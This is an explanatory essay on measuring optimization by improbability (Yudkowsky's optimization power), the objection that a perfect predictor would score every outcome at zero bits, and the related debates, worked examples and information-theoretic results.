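# Optimization relative to an observer's knowledge, and the objection from a perfect predictor

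## What does it mean to measure optimization by improbability?

In the literature on intelligence and agency, optimization is the movement of a system's state up an ordering, which ranks the system's possible states from worse to better. Examples include a gardener turning a patch of weeds into rows of beans, a thermostat bringing a cold room back to 20 degrees, and natural selection filling a habitat, over many generations, with organisms that reproduce well there. Engineers usually use the word more narrowly, to mean the search for the maximum or minimum of a mathematical function. Optimization in the wider sense doesn't require a mind. The ordering may be what a person wants, or only a ranking that an onlooker finds useful for describing what the system does.

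One well-known way to measure optimization is by improbability. States high in the ordering tend to be rare among the things that could have happened, so the smaller the chance of an outcome at least this good, the more optimization there was. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, proposed the measure in two blog posts in the autumn of 2008. The measure depends on what the observer knows, which is awkward because a perfect predictor would find nothing that happened improbable.

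### The 2008 proposal

Yudkowsky's first example in *Optimization* is a Toyota Corolla. The car contains something like 10²⁹ atoms, and almost none of the ways to arrange that many atoms produce anything that drives. Most of the arrangements that do drive are worse than the Corolla. For example, shuffling the parts of its air conditioner would almost always leave a car without a working one. The Corolla is not optimal, since some possible cars are faster or safer, but it is highly optimized because cars at least as good make up a tiny share of the possibilities. Yudkowsky uses the term "optimization processes" rather than "optimizers" partly to include natural selection and partly because a product like a nuclear power plant comes from a whole economy and a history of science, not a single optimizer.

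Six weeks later Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, set out the recipe in more detail. Rank the possible outcomes from worse to better. Take the outcome that occurred, and collect it together with every outcome that ranks equal or higher. Find the probability of landing anywhere in that collection under the baseline, which is the probability distribution over outcomes against which the achieved outcome counts as improbable. Then take minus the base-2 logarithm:

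OP(x) = −log₂ P(outcomes at least as good as x)

Here x is the outcome that occurred, P is the baseline, and OP is optimization power, in bits.

Suppose a puzzle can end in any of eight states, equally likely at baseline and ranked without ties. Only one state is at least as good as the best, so P is 1/8 and the best state scores 3 bits. Two states are at least as good as the second best, so P is 1/4 and the score is 2 bits. The third best scores about 1.4 bits and the fourth exactly 1. The worst scores 0, since every state is at least as good as the worst.

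Ties make a difference. Flip a fair coin three times and rank the results by the number of heads:

| Heads | Sequences | Chance of at least this many heads | Optimization power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | HHH | 1/8 | 3 bits |
| 2 | HHT, HTH, THH | 4/8 | 1 bit |
| 1 | HTT, THT, TTH | 7/8 | 0.19 bits |
| 0 | TTT | 8/8 | 0 bits |

The exact sequence HHT is just as improbable as HHH, at one in eight, but it scores 1 bit rather than 3 because half of all sequences are at least as good. The recipe uses the probability of all outcomes at least as good as x because the improbability of x alone is not evidence of optimization. Any exact arrangement of gravel on a driveway is extremely improbable, so a measure based on x alone would rate every driveway as highly optimized.

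Nobody optimized the three coins, of course, and one time in eight they score 3 bits anyway. Small scores come cheap.

### What a bit stands for

Each bit halves the probability. Information theorists call minus the logarithm of an event's probability its surprisal, so optimization power is the surprisal of getting an outcome at least as good as x. Rafi and Greenland (2020), in *Semantic and cognitive tools to aid statistical science*, want researchers to report test results on this scale. They compare an event with a surprisal of s bits to getting s heads in a row from a fair coin. The usual threshold for statistical significance, a probability of 0.05, is 4.3 bits, slightly more than four heads in a row. Particle physicists require nearly 22 bits to announce a discovery. Yudkowsky's benchmark is 20 bits, a target with a probability of about one in a million.

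The measure closely resembles a statistical test and shares one of its difficulties. Yudkowsky holds that highly optimized events are strong evidence for a process that optimizes. A reader replying under *Measuring Optimization Power* objected that a small probability of doing this well by chance is not enough, because one also has to ask how probable the outcome would be with an optimizer at work. If every optimizer in the neighbourhood manages at least 100 bits, then a 10-bit outcome is evidence against an optimizer, even though chance alone would do that well only once in 1,024 tries. The reader is right that detecting an optimizer requires both probabilities, and the score gives only the first.

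Logarithms also turn multiplication into addition. If two independent puzzles with eight states each are both brought to their best state, the joint baseline probability is 1/64, which is 6 bits, or 3 for each puzzle. Another reader of the post found it odd that giving the same mechanical solver the same puzzle twice doubles the total, though the machine is no stronger. The total doubles because the formula scores outcomes rather than the machine's strength. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023) scores an action by averaging OP over the action's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability given the action.

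A score for a single state also leaves out where the system started, and optimization is supposed to be movement. Alex Altair, who has worked on making the measure rigorous, therefore distinguishes two quantities. The absolute optimization of a state, Ω_abs(x), is the OP(x) already defined. The relative optimization from x to y is the difference:

Ω(y|x) = Ω_abs(y) − Ω_abs(x)

Moving the eight-state puzzle from its fourth-best state to its second-best counts as 1 bit of optimization. Letting it return to the fourth-best counts as −1 bit, and leaving it alone counts as 0 bits.

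The score does not depend on the stakes, the effort spent, or how much better one outcome is than another. Yudkowsky imagines a switch that decides whether the world survives. It is set to 0 or 1, and nobody knows which. Forcing it to the right position scores one bit. A commenter pointed out that a machine whose only goal is to keep a coin from landing heads can score about one bit at most, even if it vaporizes the coin and then uses the resources of a solar system to check that the coin is gone. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel find it unsatisfying that the formula uses only the ranking of outcomes. The second best of three equally likely outcomes scores about 0.6 bits whether it is nearly as good as the best or hardly better than the worst.

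Whether improbability measures difficulty is more contested. One reader asked Yudkowsky to compare two tasks, each of which ends in a string of ten million binary digits. In one, no two neighbouring digits may match. Only two strings qualify, so success scores 9,999,999 bits, yet a few lines of code can produce one. In the other, the string must play as a pleasant song. Far more strings qualify, so the score is lower, but the task is much harder. Yudkowsky replied that the alternating string looks easy only to someone who has already thought of the short program. It is the harder target for a searcher who tries strings at random and learns only whether each one passes. He concluded that what impresses people is a more complicated quantity, to be built from optimization power and many facts about people. This defence seems fair, though it means that a large score need not reflect much work.

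### Counting outcomes and weighting them

The eight-state example depends on a choice to treat all outcomes as equally likely. P is then the number of outcomes at least as good as the one achieved, divided by the total number of outcomes. Yudkowsky recommends this kind of counting for simple cases, and biologists had used it to arrive at the same formula five years earlier. The biochemist Jack Szostak introduced "functional information" in 2003. *Functional Information and the Emergence of Biocomplexity* (Hazen, Griffin and colleagues, 2007) defines it as minus log₂ of the fraction of a system's configurations that perform some function at least as well as a given one. One example is the set of ten-letter messages that would bring a fire engine to roughly the right corner, such as FIREONMAIN. Hazen and colleagues guess that about 1,000 of the 26¹⁰ possible strings would work, including misspellings,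 and put the functional information at about 36 bits (the arithmetic gives a figure nearer 37).

Counting works when there is an agreed list of outcomes to count. The three coins have eight possible sequences, so HHH scores 3 bits. But somebody who cares only about the number of heads could list four outcomes instead, from zero to three, and if she counts those as equal, the same result scores 2 bits. Outcomes that vary continuously, such as temperatures, can't be counted, so scoring them requires some way of measuring how much of the range each interval takes up.

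The alternative is to weight each outcome by how likely it is. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel recommend this even where counting would be possible, because the score then has a plain meaning: 2 bits means that the chance of doing this well by default was one in four. Weighting also captures differences that counting misses. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives the example of getting a taco, which is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert. Counting conceivable outcomes could give the two achievements the same score, but the taco in the desert scores far higher when outcomes are weighted by likelihood.

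How improbable an outcome is depends on whose probabilities are used. In *Probability is in the Mind*, published earlier the same year, Yudkowsky argues that a probability is a degree of belief, a measure of how strongly someone with certain information expects a thing to happen. Suppose a person learns that a coin is biased, but not in which direction. On the frequentist view, the probability of heads is a long-run frequency that belongs to the coin, so it can be anything except one half. Yudkowsky answers one half, because he takes the probability to describe the person's uncertainty, and the person's information favours neither side.

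He then imagines an automatic coin-flipper that produces heads half the time over a long run. An ordinary onlooker gives the next toss a 0.5 probability of heads. A robot with very sharp eyes and a good grasp of physics watches the machine wind up and can predict the toss with 90% accuracy. On the degree-of-belief view, the two numbers reflect different states of partial information, and neither is the real probability, because there isn't one.

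Suppose heads ranks above tails and this toss lands heads. The formula then gives an optimization power of 1 bit with the onlooker's probabilities. With the robot's, it gives 0.15 bits if the robot expected heads and 3.3 bits if it expected tails, even though the toss and the ordering are the same in all three cases.

In *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems*, Wong, Cleland and colleagues (2023) apply functional information to minerals and stars as well as to living things. They grant that its value depends on which function one has in mind and on the system's environment, but they argue that this dependence "is not subjective", because anyone can specify both objectively. That is a reasonable answer for a count of RNA sequences, but it doesn't carry over to a P made of somebody's beliefs, since two people can agree about the function and the environment and still expect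 different things, as the onlooker and the robot do.

The formula uses a probability distribution over outcomes but doesn't specify which one. In one passage, Yudkowsky describes it as a random selection from the space of outcomes. In another, he describes it as the probabilities "in the absence of optimization", so the score measures how surprised someone would be by the outcome if they assumed no optimization process was present. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel use an agent's beliefs about what will happen if she does nothing or takes some default action. But an observer's all-in beliefs, meaning her probabilities given everything she knows, including what she knows about the optimizer, fit the formula just as well.

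## Why does a fully informed predictor find no optimization?

If an observer uses all her beliefs as the baseline, a machine scores lower the more confidently she expects it to succeed, which is strange because the machine does the same work either way. Suppose she knows a puzzle-solving machine well and expects it to reach the best of eight states 99 times in 100. When it does, the result scores −log₂ 0.99, or about 0.014 bits. For somebody who has never heard of the machine and treats the eight states as equally likely, the same result scores 3 bits. If the first observer were certain of the result, the score would drop to 0.

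Written out in steps, the objection runs as follows:

1. The amount of optimization in an outcome is its optimization power, −log₂ P(outcomes at least as good).
2. P is the observer's all-in beliefs.
3. There could be a perfect predictor, an observer who knows the exact state of the world and its laws and can compute everything that follows.
4. So when a perfect predictor does the measuring, every outcome contains 0 bits of optimization. (From 1, 2 and 3.)
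5. The amount of optimization in an outcome is the same whoever measures it.
6. So no outcome contains any optimization. (From 4 and 5.)
7. But some outcomes do contain optimization, such as the rows of beans where a gardener found weeds.

Lines 6 and 7 contradict each other, so at least one premise is false. Each denial leads to a different position:

| Premise denied | Resulting position |
|---|---|
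| 1. The score is the amount of optimization | Optimization is something other than improbability, or improbability is only a gauge of it |
| 2. P is the observer's all-in beliefs | The baseline should leave out some of what the observer knows |
| 3. There could be a perfect predictor | Nothing could know that much, even in principle |
| 5. The amount is the same for every observer | Optimization exists only relative to an observer |
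| 7. Some outcomes contain optimization | Nothing really optimizes anything |

Lines 1, 2 and 5 clash even without the predictor whenever two observers have different beliefs, as the onlooker and the sharp-eyed robot do when they watch the coin-flipper. An obvious repair is to trust the observer with better information, as we would if two people disagreed about the height of a tower. The predictor rules out this repair, because applying it to optimization means ultimately trusting the best-informed observer there could be, whose answer is 0 for everything.

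### Laplace's intelligence

The idea of a perfect predictor goes back to 1814, when the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace described one in *Essay on probabilities*. He imagined an intelligence that knows all the forces of nature and the position of every thing at one instant, and is vast enough to do the calculations. To it, he wrote, "nothing would be uncertain", and it would see the future as plainly as the past. Laplace regarded astronomy as a feeble human approximation to this intelligence, and thought people would always remain infinitely far from it.

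The zero in line 4 follows from the predictor's certainty. Let x be the outcome that will happen. The predictor's P assigns probability 1 to x. Every outcome is at least as good as itself, so the set of outcomes at least as good as x includes x and also has probability 1. The amount of optimization is minus the logarithm of this probability, which is 0.

This derivation doesn't depend on the ordering or on how good x is. A perfect predictor gives 0 bits to whichever state the puzzle ends up in, even if it is the best or the worst. Outcomes better than x have probability 0 and would score infinitely many bits, but none of them occur. Altair's relative optimization is also 0. Suppose the predictor foresees weeds in March and beans in July. If it scores each state by its beliefs about the month in which that state occurs, both scores are 0, and so is the difference.

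Laplace's view of probability makes line 2 seem natural. He held that a molecule of air follows a path as fixed as a planet's orbit, and that the only difference comes from human ignorance. He wrote, "Probability is relative, in part to this ignorance, in part to our knowledge." He based the counting rule on ignorance too, calling cases equally possible when we are equally undecided about them. On that reading, even the count of eight puzzle states reflects somebody's indecision, and the predictor is never undecided. Biologists who count RNA sequences can deny line 2 by replying that their fraction is just a fraction and doesn't represent anyone's state of mind.

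His main illustration is a comet. In 1456 its long tail terrified people across Europe, who took it for a sign of heaven's anger. Edmond Halley later recognized that the comets seen in 1531, 1607 and 1682 were the same one and predicted its next return, and by 1759 scholars were waiting for it. The comet was behaving as it had in 1456, but people now knew enough to expect it.

Laplace drew a wider lesson that comes close to the objection. He wrote that people who did not know the true causes of events had attributed them to "final causes", meaning purposes, when they looked orderly and to chance when they did not. He thought that both explanations only expressed ignorance and would disappear as knowledge grew. This does not commit him to denying line 7, because he was criticizing appeals to omens and divine wrath, and he counted motives among the real causes of action. He held that even the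 freest will cannot act without a motive. The intelligence he imagined would therefore foresee the beans partly by knowing what the gardener wants, and it would still score them at 0.

### Much less knowledge is enough

The score can be low even for an observer who is far from omniscient, so we can't dismiss the problem at line 3 on the grounds that no real observer is anything like Laplace's intelligence. If an observer uses her all-in beliefs and is calibrated, meaning that her probabilities match how often things happen, then outcomes behave like draws from her own distribution. She can then expect a score of at most 1.44 bits, however strong the optimizer is. The derivation is this report's own, though its main step is a standard fact in statistics.

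Write T(x) for the probability, under P, of an outcome at least as good as x, so that OP(x) = −log₂ T(x). A score of k bits or more means that T(x) is at most 2⁻ᵏ. Among all the outcomes that score this high, let w be the worst. Every one of them is at least as good as w, so they all belong to the collection whose probability is T(w), and T(w) is at most 2⁻ᵏ because w is itself one of the high scorers. Therefore

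P(OP ≥ k) ≤ 2⁻ᵏ

This assumes a finite list of outcomes, but the same bound holds for continuous ones. To get the average, add up these chances over all values of k, which is a legitimate way to average any quantity that is never negative:

E[OP] = ∫₀^∞ P(OP ≥ k) dk ≤ ∫₀^∞ 2⁻ᵏ dk = 1/ln 2 ≈ 1.44 bits

Calibration matters because P appears twice, once in computing the score and once as the frequency with which outcomes occur.

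The eight equally likely states score 3, 2, 1.42, 1, 0.68, 0.42, 0.19 and 0 bits, from best to worst. One of the eight scores 3 bits, two score at least 2, and four score at least 1, which is exactly what the bound allows. The average is 1.09 bits. With a hundred equally likely states it is 1.40, and it approaches 1.44 as the number of states grows. Ties lower the average, which is only 0.82 bits for the three coins ranked by number of heads.

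A larger example shows how much an observer's knowledge can lower the score. Suppose a machine searches 2¹⁰⁰ ranked designs and always finds one of the best 2²⁰, roughly a million, each equally likely. An observer who considers all 2¹⁰⁰ designs equally likely gives every result at least 80 bits. A second observer knows the machine's record but can't predict which of the million designs it will find. Her score for each result is exactly 80 bits lower, and her average is 1.44 bits. If engineers improve the machine until it always finds one of the best thousand or so, the first observer's scores rise by about ten bits on average, but the second observer's average is still 1.44 bits once she has learned of the improvement. She would get the same average from a fair lottery with a million ranked prizes.

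The same average appears in hypothesis testing. T(x) has the form of a P-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if some hypothesis is true. In *Technical Issues in the Interpretation of S-values*, Greenland and Rafi (2020) note that minus log₂ of a valid P-value averages 1.443 bits when the hypothesis is true, and they describe this as the expected "noise" in a test. P-values from discrete data are usually higher than the ideal, so their scores average less, as with the eight states.

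An observer with all-in beliefs includes the optimizer in her picture of the world, and her score tests that whole picture. If she is calibrated, she will see 20 bits or more at most about once in a million times. If she sees such scores often, she has evidence that the optimizer is stronger than she thought. The all-in score can therefore reveal her mistakes, but once she has corrected them, it does not indicate how strong the optimizer is.

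Adding up scores over many occasions doesn't distinguish puzzles from lotteries. The all-in scores from a hundred puzzles can total 144 bits on average, but so can the scores from a hundred lotteries. Greenland and Rafi make the matching correction for statistical tests. The sum of many scores grows with the number of tests even when there is nothing to find, so a fair summary has to allow for that growth. If the observer ranks the hundred results together as one outcome and scores it once, the limit of 1.44 bits applies again.

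MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel's *Optimisation Measures* (2023), the sequel to their first post, reaches a related result from another direction. They write an action's average score, as before, with a default p and the distribution pₐ that action a produces:

OP(p, pₐ) = −E_{x∼pₐ} log₂ p(outcomes at least as good as x)

Using all-in beliefs sets p equal to pₐ, as though the action had changed nothing. The two authors wanted a measure that gives 0 whenever an action leaves the expected value of the outcome unchanged, and they show that this formula doesn't. If every outcome has a nonzero probability by default, the formula gives 0 only when the action makes the worst outcome certain. So the 1.44 bits is the most the formula can give, on average, to an action that makes no difference.

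Further knowledge then reduces even this remaining score on average, though it can raise the score in a single case, as it does when the robot expects tails but the coin lands heads. If heads ranks above tails, the ordinary onlooker averages 0.5 bits per toss. A calibrated robot that is right 90% of the time, and expects heads as often as tails, averages 0.23, and Laplace's intelligence averages 0. For any ordering, the average all-in score is a concave function of the observer's probabilities, which means that splitting her uncertainty into better-informed cases never increases the average.

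Abram Demski (2023), in *Meaning and Agency*, makes the point with Yudkowsky's example of a visitor whose friend drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. The visitor can't predict the turns, but his actual beliefs make it very likely that he will arrive in good time, whatever the route. To make the arrival improbable, he has to use a different probability distribution, which must "forget the existence of the agency" while keeping his other beliefs. Demski finds this artificial, and doubts that anyone could write down a general procedure for constructing one without first having a way to detect agents.

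### Baker and Altair

Garrett Baker raised the objection in May 2023 in the comments under *Towards Measures of Optimisation*. He was sceptical of any measure that uses prior probabilities to calculate how narrow a target the agent hit. On such a measure, he wrote, learning more about an agent's inner workings should make its outputs objectively less optimized. An optimization algorithm you wrote yourself should even stop counting as one, because you know where it will land. He knew of proposed fixes, but they all seemed ad hoc to him.

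The complaint about writing the algorithm had a precedent. When *Measuring Optimization Power* appeared in 2008, researchers had recently produced a program that plays provably correct checkers. A critic wanted to take the difficulty of the search into account, and Yudkowsky replied that by this logic checkers now requires no optimization power, since a machine can solve it as deterministically as water runs downhill. Another reader took the remark at face value and objected that it would be very odd to call something an optimization problem only until somebody has the solution. Yudkowsky then clarified that he considered the program's determinism "entirely irrelevant" and counted the program as an optimization process, the most powerful one possible for checkers.

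Yet the post describes the effect that bothered Baker. Yudkowsky notes that a solution obvious to a human will seem probable to her, so an equally good solution will not impress her much, even if a chimpanzee or a snail would find it very hard. Similarly, the programmers of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, may see writing the program as the only feat of optimization, whereas the program has to search for good moves afresh in every game. Yudkowsky treats all this as a fact about what impresses people. That explanation is fair, but it works only if the real amount of optimization is measured against some other baseline, one that excludes knowledge of the solution.

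Alex Altair gives such a restriction in his reply to Baker. He keeps Yudkowsky's reading of the score as surprise "in the absence of optimization", and adds that the observer needn't believe that no optimizer is present. If she conditions instead on the presence of an optimizer, the surprise disappears. For Altair, her extra knowledge makes the result less surprising to her without making the system objectively less of an optimizer. He is denying line 2, the premise that P is everything the observer believes.

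This is a good reply for an ordinary observer, but the perfect predictor is a harder case. The usual formula for the probability of A given B divides the probability of both by the probability of B. The predictor knows that optimizers exist, so it assigns probability 0 to "no optimizer is present", and the formula divides by 0. In the discussion under his post, Demski favours a view he credits to the philosopher Alan Hájek, that conditional probabilities are basic and can exist even when B has probability 0. For example, one can sensibly ask how likely a meteor is to hit land given that it hits exactly on the equator, although an exact hit has probability 0. A map of the equator helps a lot in answering that question, but it is much less clear what the predictor should expect of a garden in a world without optimizers, where there might be weeds, bare rock or no plants at all. Altair's condition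 seems to need a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened if something had been different. One reply in the thread explicitly uses a counterfactual, with the example of a robot that tidies a room.

Baker objected, "But then if you know everything, then nothing ever will be an optimizer!" He granted that he too would be less surprised if he knew more, but he thought a definition built on priors missed what is fundamental. He compared it to a bad definition of an atom, under which you can tell whether "an atom is happening" by checking how well that hypothesis predicts the world. To find which parts of the world are atoms, you replace one section after another with random noise and call the smallest section whose replacement rules out the hypothesis an atom. Baker doubted that anyone could develop an atomic theory from that.

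His comparison relies on lines 5 and 7. Atoms exist, and there are as many of them for an expert chemist as for a child, however little their behaviour surprises the chemist. If optimization is like that, it can't be improbability relative to an observer, so Baker's target is line 1. Unlike the predictor, the comparison also shows that the score applies to an outcome and doesn't identify which part of the world did the optimizing.

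Altair answered that the score measures optimization but does not define it. He defines optimization as a system's state moving up an ordering. Similarly, objects have length, and there is zero length where there is no object, but nobody defines an object as a thing that has length. On this view, line 1 is wrong about what optimization is, though the score may still be a good measure. A perfect predictor can watch a garden go from weeds to beans and recognize that its state has moved up the ordering, whatever number the formula gives, so line 6 no longer follows.

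Altair's analogy supports the existence of optimization better than it supports the score. In the analogy, zero length means there is no object, but in the objection the score is zero even though there is plainly something to measure. To get a sensible number, he still needs his earlier reply that P must not include knowledge of the optimizer. Another participant raised the same weakness. Length seems to belong to the object itself, since two people with different expectations can measure a table and get the same number, whereas Yudkowsky's score seems to belong to someone's model of the object.

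Baker's position also has a problem. A commenter who described his intuition as the opposite of Baker's imagined a list of outcomes that starts with "the laws of physics continue unbroken" and then includes a huge number of ways of breaking them. If the first outcome ranks at the top and all the others count equally, anything counts as an extremely strong optimizer merely because the laws of physics hold. To avoid this, a measure needs a prior over what would have happened anyway. The commenter thought that anyone who tried to do without one would end up relying on one while pretending it was objective.

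## How can an observer foresee the outcome but not the actions?

An observer whose all-in score for a result is close to 0 must have expected that result, but she may have had no idea how it would come about. Yudkowsky described this situation in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), shortly before he published his measure, using the examples of a chess champion and a drive to the airport. A perfect predictor is never in this situation because it foresees each action as surely as the result.

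### Kasparov and the airport

Yudkowsky cannot predict the moves of Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, or those of Mr. G, an imaginary grandmaster who is strong but not a contender for the title. In any position, Yudkowsky can only look for the best move he can see himself, so he makes the same guess whichever of the two is playing. That makes it unclear what he believes when he believes that Kasparov is the better player.

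Yudkowsky answers that the belief is about how the game will end. The possible final positions divide into wins for Kasparov, draws and wins for Mr. G (a resignation counts as a move into a lost position). Thinking that Kasparov is the better player means putting more probability on the positions he wins. This gives almost no information about where the pieces will stand, but it is still a prediction, because a win for Mr. G would count against it. Yudkowsky can make it because he knows Kasparov's goal and thinks Kasparov is good enough to achieve it.

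In the airport case, which Demski borrowed, the visitor can't tell at any junction whether his friend will go left, right or straight on. Yet before he got into the car, he was confident that they would reach the airport, and he would have been just as confident if the friend had lived across town and had to make completely different turns. He is confident because he believes that his friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to get there, and knows the city. Yudkowsky points out that knowing the city is a relation between the friend and the streets. The visitor can be sure of this relation without knowing any street names.

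Ordinary prediction starts from the present and works forward. For example, you can predict where the planets will be by calculating, step by step, how they move from their current positions. Some problems have a shortcut. If a coin starts heads up and flips over every minute, you can work out that it will show heads after a hundred minutes without imagining each flip. You can use the same rule to find which face will show after any other number of minutes. The visitor, however, can predict the destination of the drive without predicting any of the turns, and he doesn't even need to know the starting point.

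One reader, arguing from control theory, replied that there is nothing strange here. If he sets a thermostat to 20 degrees, he can predict the room's temperature indefinitely, but not when the heating will switch on, because that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. He added that astronomers don't simulate the solar system step by step. They use a formula for each body's orbit around the Sun and correct it for the pull of the other bodies. He is right about the astronomers, but their formula also gives the positions at every date along the way, so the contrast with the drive remains. He also explained well why the visitor's prediction works: "the actions were chosen to produce the result." If the road ahead is closed, the friend will pick another for the same reason he picked the first.

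Arbital's article *Vingean uncertainty* distinguishes predicting an outcome from predicting the actions that lead to it, using an imaginary chess player called RandomBlue. In each position, you write down how likely you think Deep Blue is to make each legal move, and RandomBlue picks its move at random using your probabilities. On every turn, you assign the same probabilities to both players' moves, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, the move probably has a strength you missed, and your prospects are worse than you thought, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

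So your expectation about who will win doesn't come from your probabilities for the separate moves. Demski later built his definition of Vingean agency on this state of mind. Arbital attributes it to a lack of logical omniscience, meaning that people don't know everything that follows from what they know. You can see the whole chessboard, and with unlimited computing power you could work out the best move yourself. In the airport case, the visitor lacks ordinary information, the layout of the streets, so that case is much easier to put into numbers.

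### The drive in numbers

Suppose the drive passes ten junctions, and at each one the friend can go left, right or straight on. There are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible routes, and exactly one reaches the airport in time. The passenger thinks each route is equally likely to be the right one. She is 99% confident that the friend will find it, but if he fails, she has no idea which wrong route he will take.

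Her guess about any single turn has one chance in three of being right, and watching the earlier turns doesn't help her guess the later ones. If a car that picked each turn at random replaced the friend, her probabilities for the turns would stay the same, but her probability of arriving in time would fall from 99% to 1 in 59,049. An arrival scores 0.014 bits with the friend's 99% as the baseline and 15.85 bits with the random car's odds.

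If the passenger multiplied her ten guesses together as though the friend's turns were unrelated to the layout, she would give him the same odds as the random car. The table shows this mistake for a single junction and a friend who always turns the right way. In each cell, the first number is the passenger's actual probability for that combination, and the number in brackets is the result of multiplying.

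| | Airport is to the left | Airport is straight on | Airport is to the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Friend goes left** | 1/3 (1/9) | 0 (1/9) | 0 (1/9) |
| **Friend goes straight on** | 0 (1/9) | 1/3 (1/9) | 0 (1/9) |
| **Friend goes right** | 0 (1/9) | 0 (1/9) | 1/3 (1/9) |

Every row and column adds up to 1/3 in both sets of numbers, so the probabilities of each turn and each layout are the same in both, and only the probabilities of the combinations differ. The car goes the right way in the three diagonal cells, which add up to 1 under her actual beliefs and to 1/3 if she multiplies the probabilities of the turn and the layout. She therefore knows that the car will go the right way without knowing which turn it will take or how the streets are laid out.

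Another reader of *Belief in Intelligence* noticed the same thing in numerical computing. Programmers sometimes track rounding errors by carrying a range of possible values through every step of a calculation. When a calculation converges slowly on an accurate answer, the ranges can grow very wide even though the actual error is small. For example, a number minus itself is always 0, but if we know only that the number lies between 0 and 1 and treat its two appearances as unrelated, we get a range from −1 to 1.

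The amount that multiplying leaves out has a standard name, mutual information. Let A be the route the friend takes and L the layout, meaning which of the 59,049 routes is the right one. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling*, an introduction to the information theory of control, gives the definition, which in these letters is:

I(A;L) = H(A) − H(A|L)

H(A) is the entropy of A, the average surprisal of learning which route the friend took. H(A|L) is the average surprisal left for someone who already knows the layout. The mutual information is therefore how much learning the layout reduces the observer's uncertainty about the route. It is also how much watching the route would reduce her uncertainty about the layout.

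For a friend who always finds the way, H(A) is log₂ 59,049, or 15.85 bits, because the passenger considers all routes equally likely. H(A|L) is 0, because anyone who knew the layout would know the route. So the mutual information is 15.85 bits. The gap between the two estimates of arrival is the same:

log₂ (1 ÷ 1/59,049) = log₂ 59,049 = 15.85 bits

The two figures agree because mutual information is also the average, over what actually happens, of the logarithm of a ratio. The ratio is the probability of a combination of route and layout divided by the product of their separate probabilities. With this friend, only matching combinations happen. Each has a probability of 1/59,049, and the product of the separate probabilities is 1/59,049², so the ratio is always 59,049. Each of the ten junctions contributes log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits, to its logarithm.

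*Do-Divergence* proves a general version of this result for any agent that makes observations O, takes actions A and brings about an outcome X. It compares the outcomes the agent really gets with those it would get by taking the same mix of actions blindly, without regard to its observations. The notation for acting blindly is do(A). The difference between the two sets of outcomes is a divergence, D, the average over what really happens of the logarithm of the real probability divided by the blind one. The theorem and its proof fit on three lines:

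D(P(X) ‖ P(X|do(A)))
≤ D(P(X,A,O) ‖ P(X,A,O|do(A)))
= E[log₂ P(A|O) − log₂ P(A)] = I(A;O)

The inequality holds because ignoring the actions and observations can only make the two cases harder to tell apart. In the next step, the probabilities of the observations, and of each outcome given the action and observation, cancel because they are the same in both cases. Only the dependence between actions and observations remains. So an agent can't beat its blind counterpart by more bits than the mutual information between its actions and its observations.

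The friend who always arrives reaches this limit, but most drivers would fall short. Suppose a driver knows the right way at the first five junctions and guesses at the other five. His turns share 7.92 bits with the layout, but he arrives only once in 243 trips, and the divergence for arrival is just 0.03 bits. A perverse driver could go left wherever he should go straight on, straight on wherever he should go right, and right wherever he should go left. His turns would share the full 15.85 bits with the layout, and he would never arrive. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* gives a similar example of a player who has to match a string of binary digits and deliberately enters the opposite of every digit. A driver needs mutual information with the layout to beat the blind driver, but having it doesn't guarantee that he will.

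### Giving the predictor the map

Like the all-in score, the mutual information depends on the passenger's beliefs. If she already knows the right way at the first four junctions, only six remain uncertain, and the mutual information falls to 9.51 bits. If she has the whole map, it is 0, because watching the turns can't teach her anything about a layout she already knows. This is true even if she has never met the driver and can't predict what he'll do.

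A perfect predictor has the map and also knows which turns the friend will make. It assigns probability 1 to each of the ten turns, so it assigns probability 1 to the whole route and to arrival, and the gap is 0 bits. Its beliefs about the friend who knows the city are no different from its beliefs about a random car that happens to take the right route.

But the friend would still have turned differently in a different city, and the predictor can compute this counterfactual. It can start from a state much like the actual one, but with different streets and a friend who has learned his way around them, and work out where he drives. Repeating this for all 59,049 layouts gives a list that pairs each layout with a route. For the friend who always finds the way, every route on the list is the right one for its layout.

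Suppose a car replays a fixed list of ten turns that somebody wrote down after a successful trip. In the actual city, it makes the same turns as the friend and also reaches the airport, so the predictor assigns 0 bits to both arrivals. In the other 59,048 layouts, the car makes the same ten turns and misses the airport. The predictor can find this difference without being uncertain about anything, because the difference depends on what the friend and the car would do, not on what anyone expects.

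This calculation is more definite than the one Altair's reply requires, since the friend stays where he is and the predictor doesn't have to imagine a world without optimizers, but it still involves choices. If someone moved the airport overnight without telling the friend, he would drive to the old site, at least until he noticed the signs. So the predictor has to decide whether the friend knows about the change. To get a number, it also has to weight the layouts. With equal weights, the list gives 15.85 bits for the friend and 0 for the replaying car, but the weights no longer represent anybody's beliefs, and the predictor can't derive them from its knowledge of the actual city. The predictor can work out whether the friend adapts to a given change, but the number of bits his adaptability is worth depends on which changes are counted and how they are weighted.

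### Pinball, mountains and gases

We can sometimes foresee where something will end up but not how it will get there, even when no optimizer is at work. A reader of *Belief in Intelligence* gave the example of a pinball. Nobody can calculate its path off the bumpers, but everyone knows it will end up in the hole at the bottom. "Is gravity really such a genius?" the reader asked. Altair says he can predict that mountains will wear down, although he knows very little about the chemistry of rocks. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares themselves give the example of an ice cube in hot water, in a passage from their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that Lincoln Quirk quotes in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* The ice will melt, although nobody could say where each molecule will be in ten minutes.

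Altair accepts erosion as an optimization process, since his definition allows an ordering in which lower mountains rank higher. The examples are a problem for anyone who wants the pattern to pick out something more like the friend, whose steps depend on where they lead, because the steps by which erosion flattens a mountain don't depend on that result.

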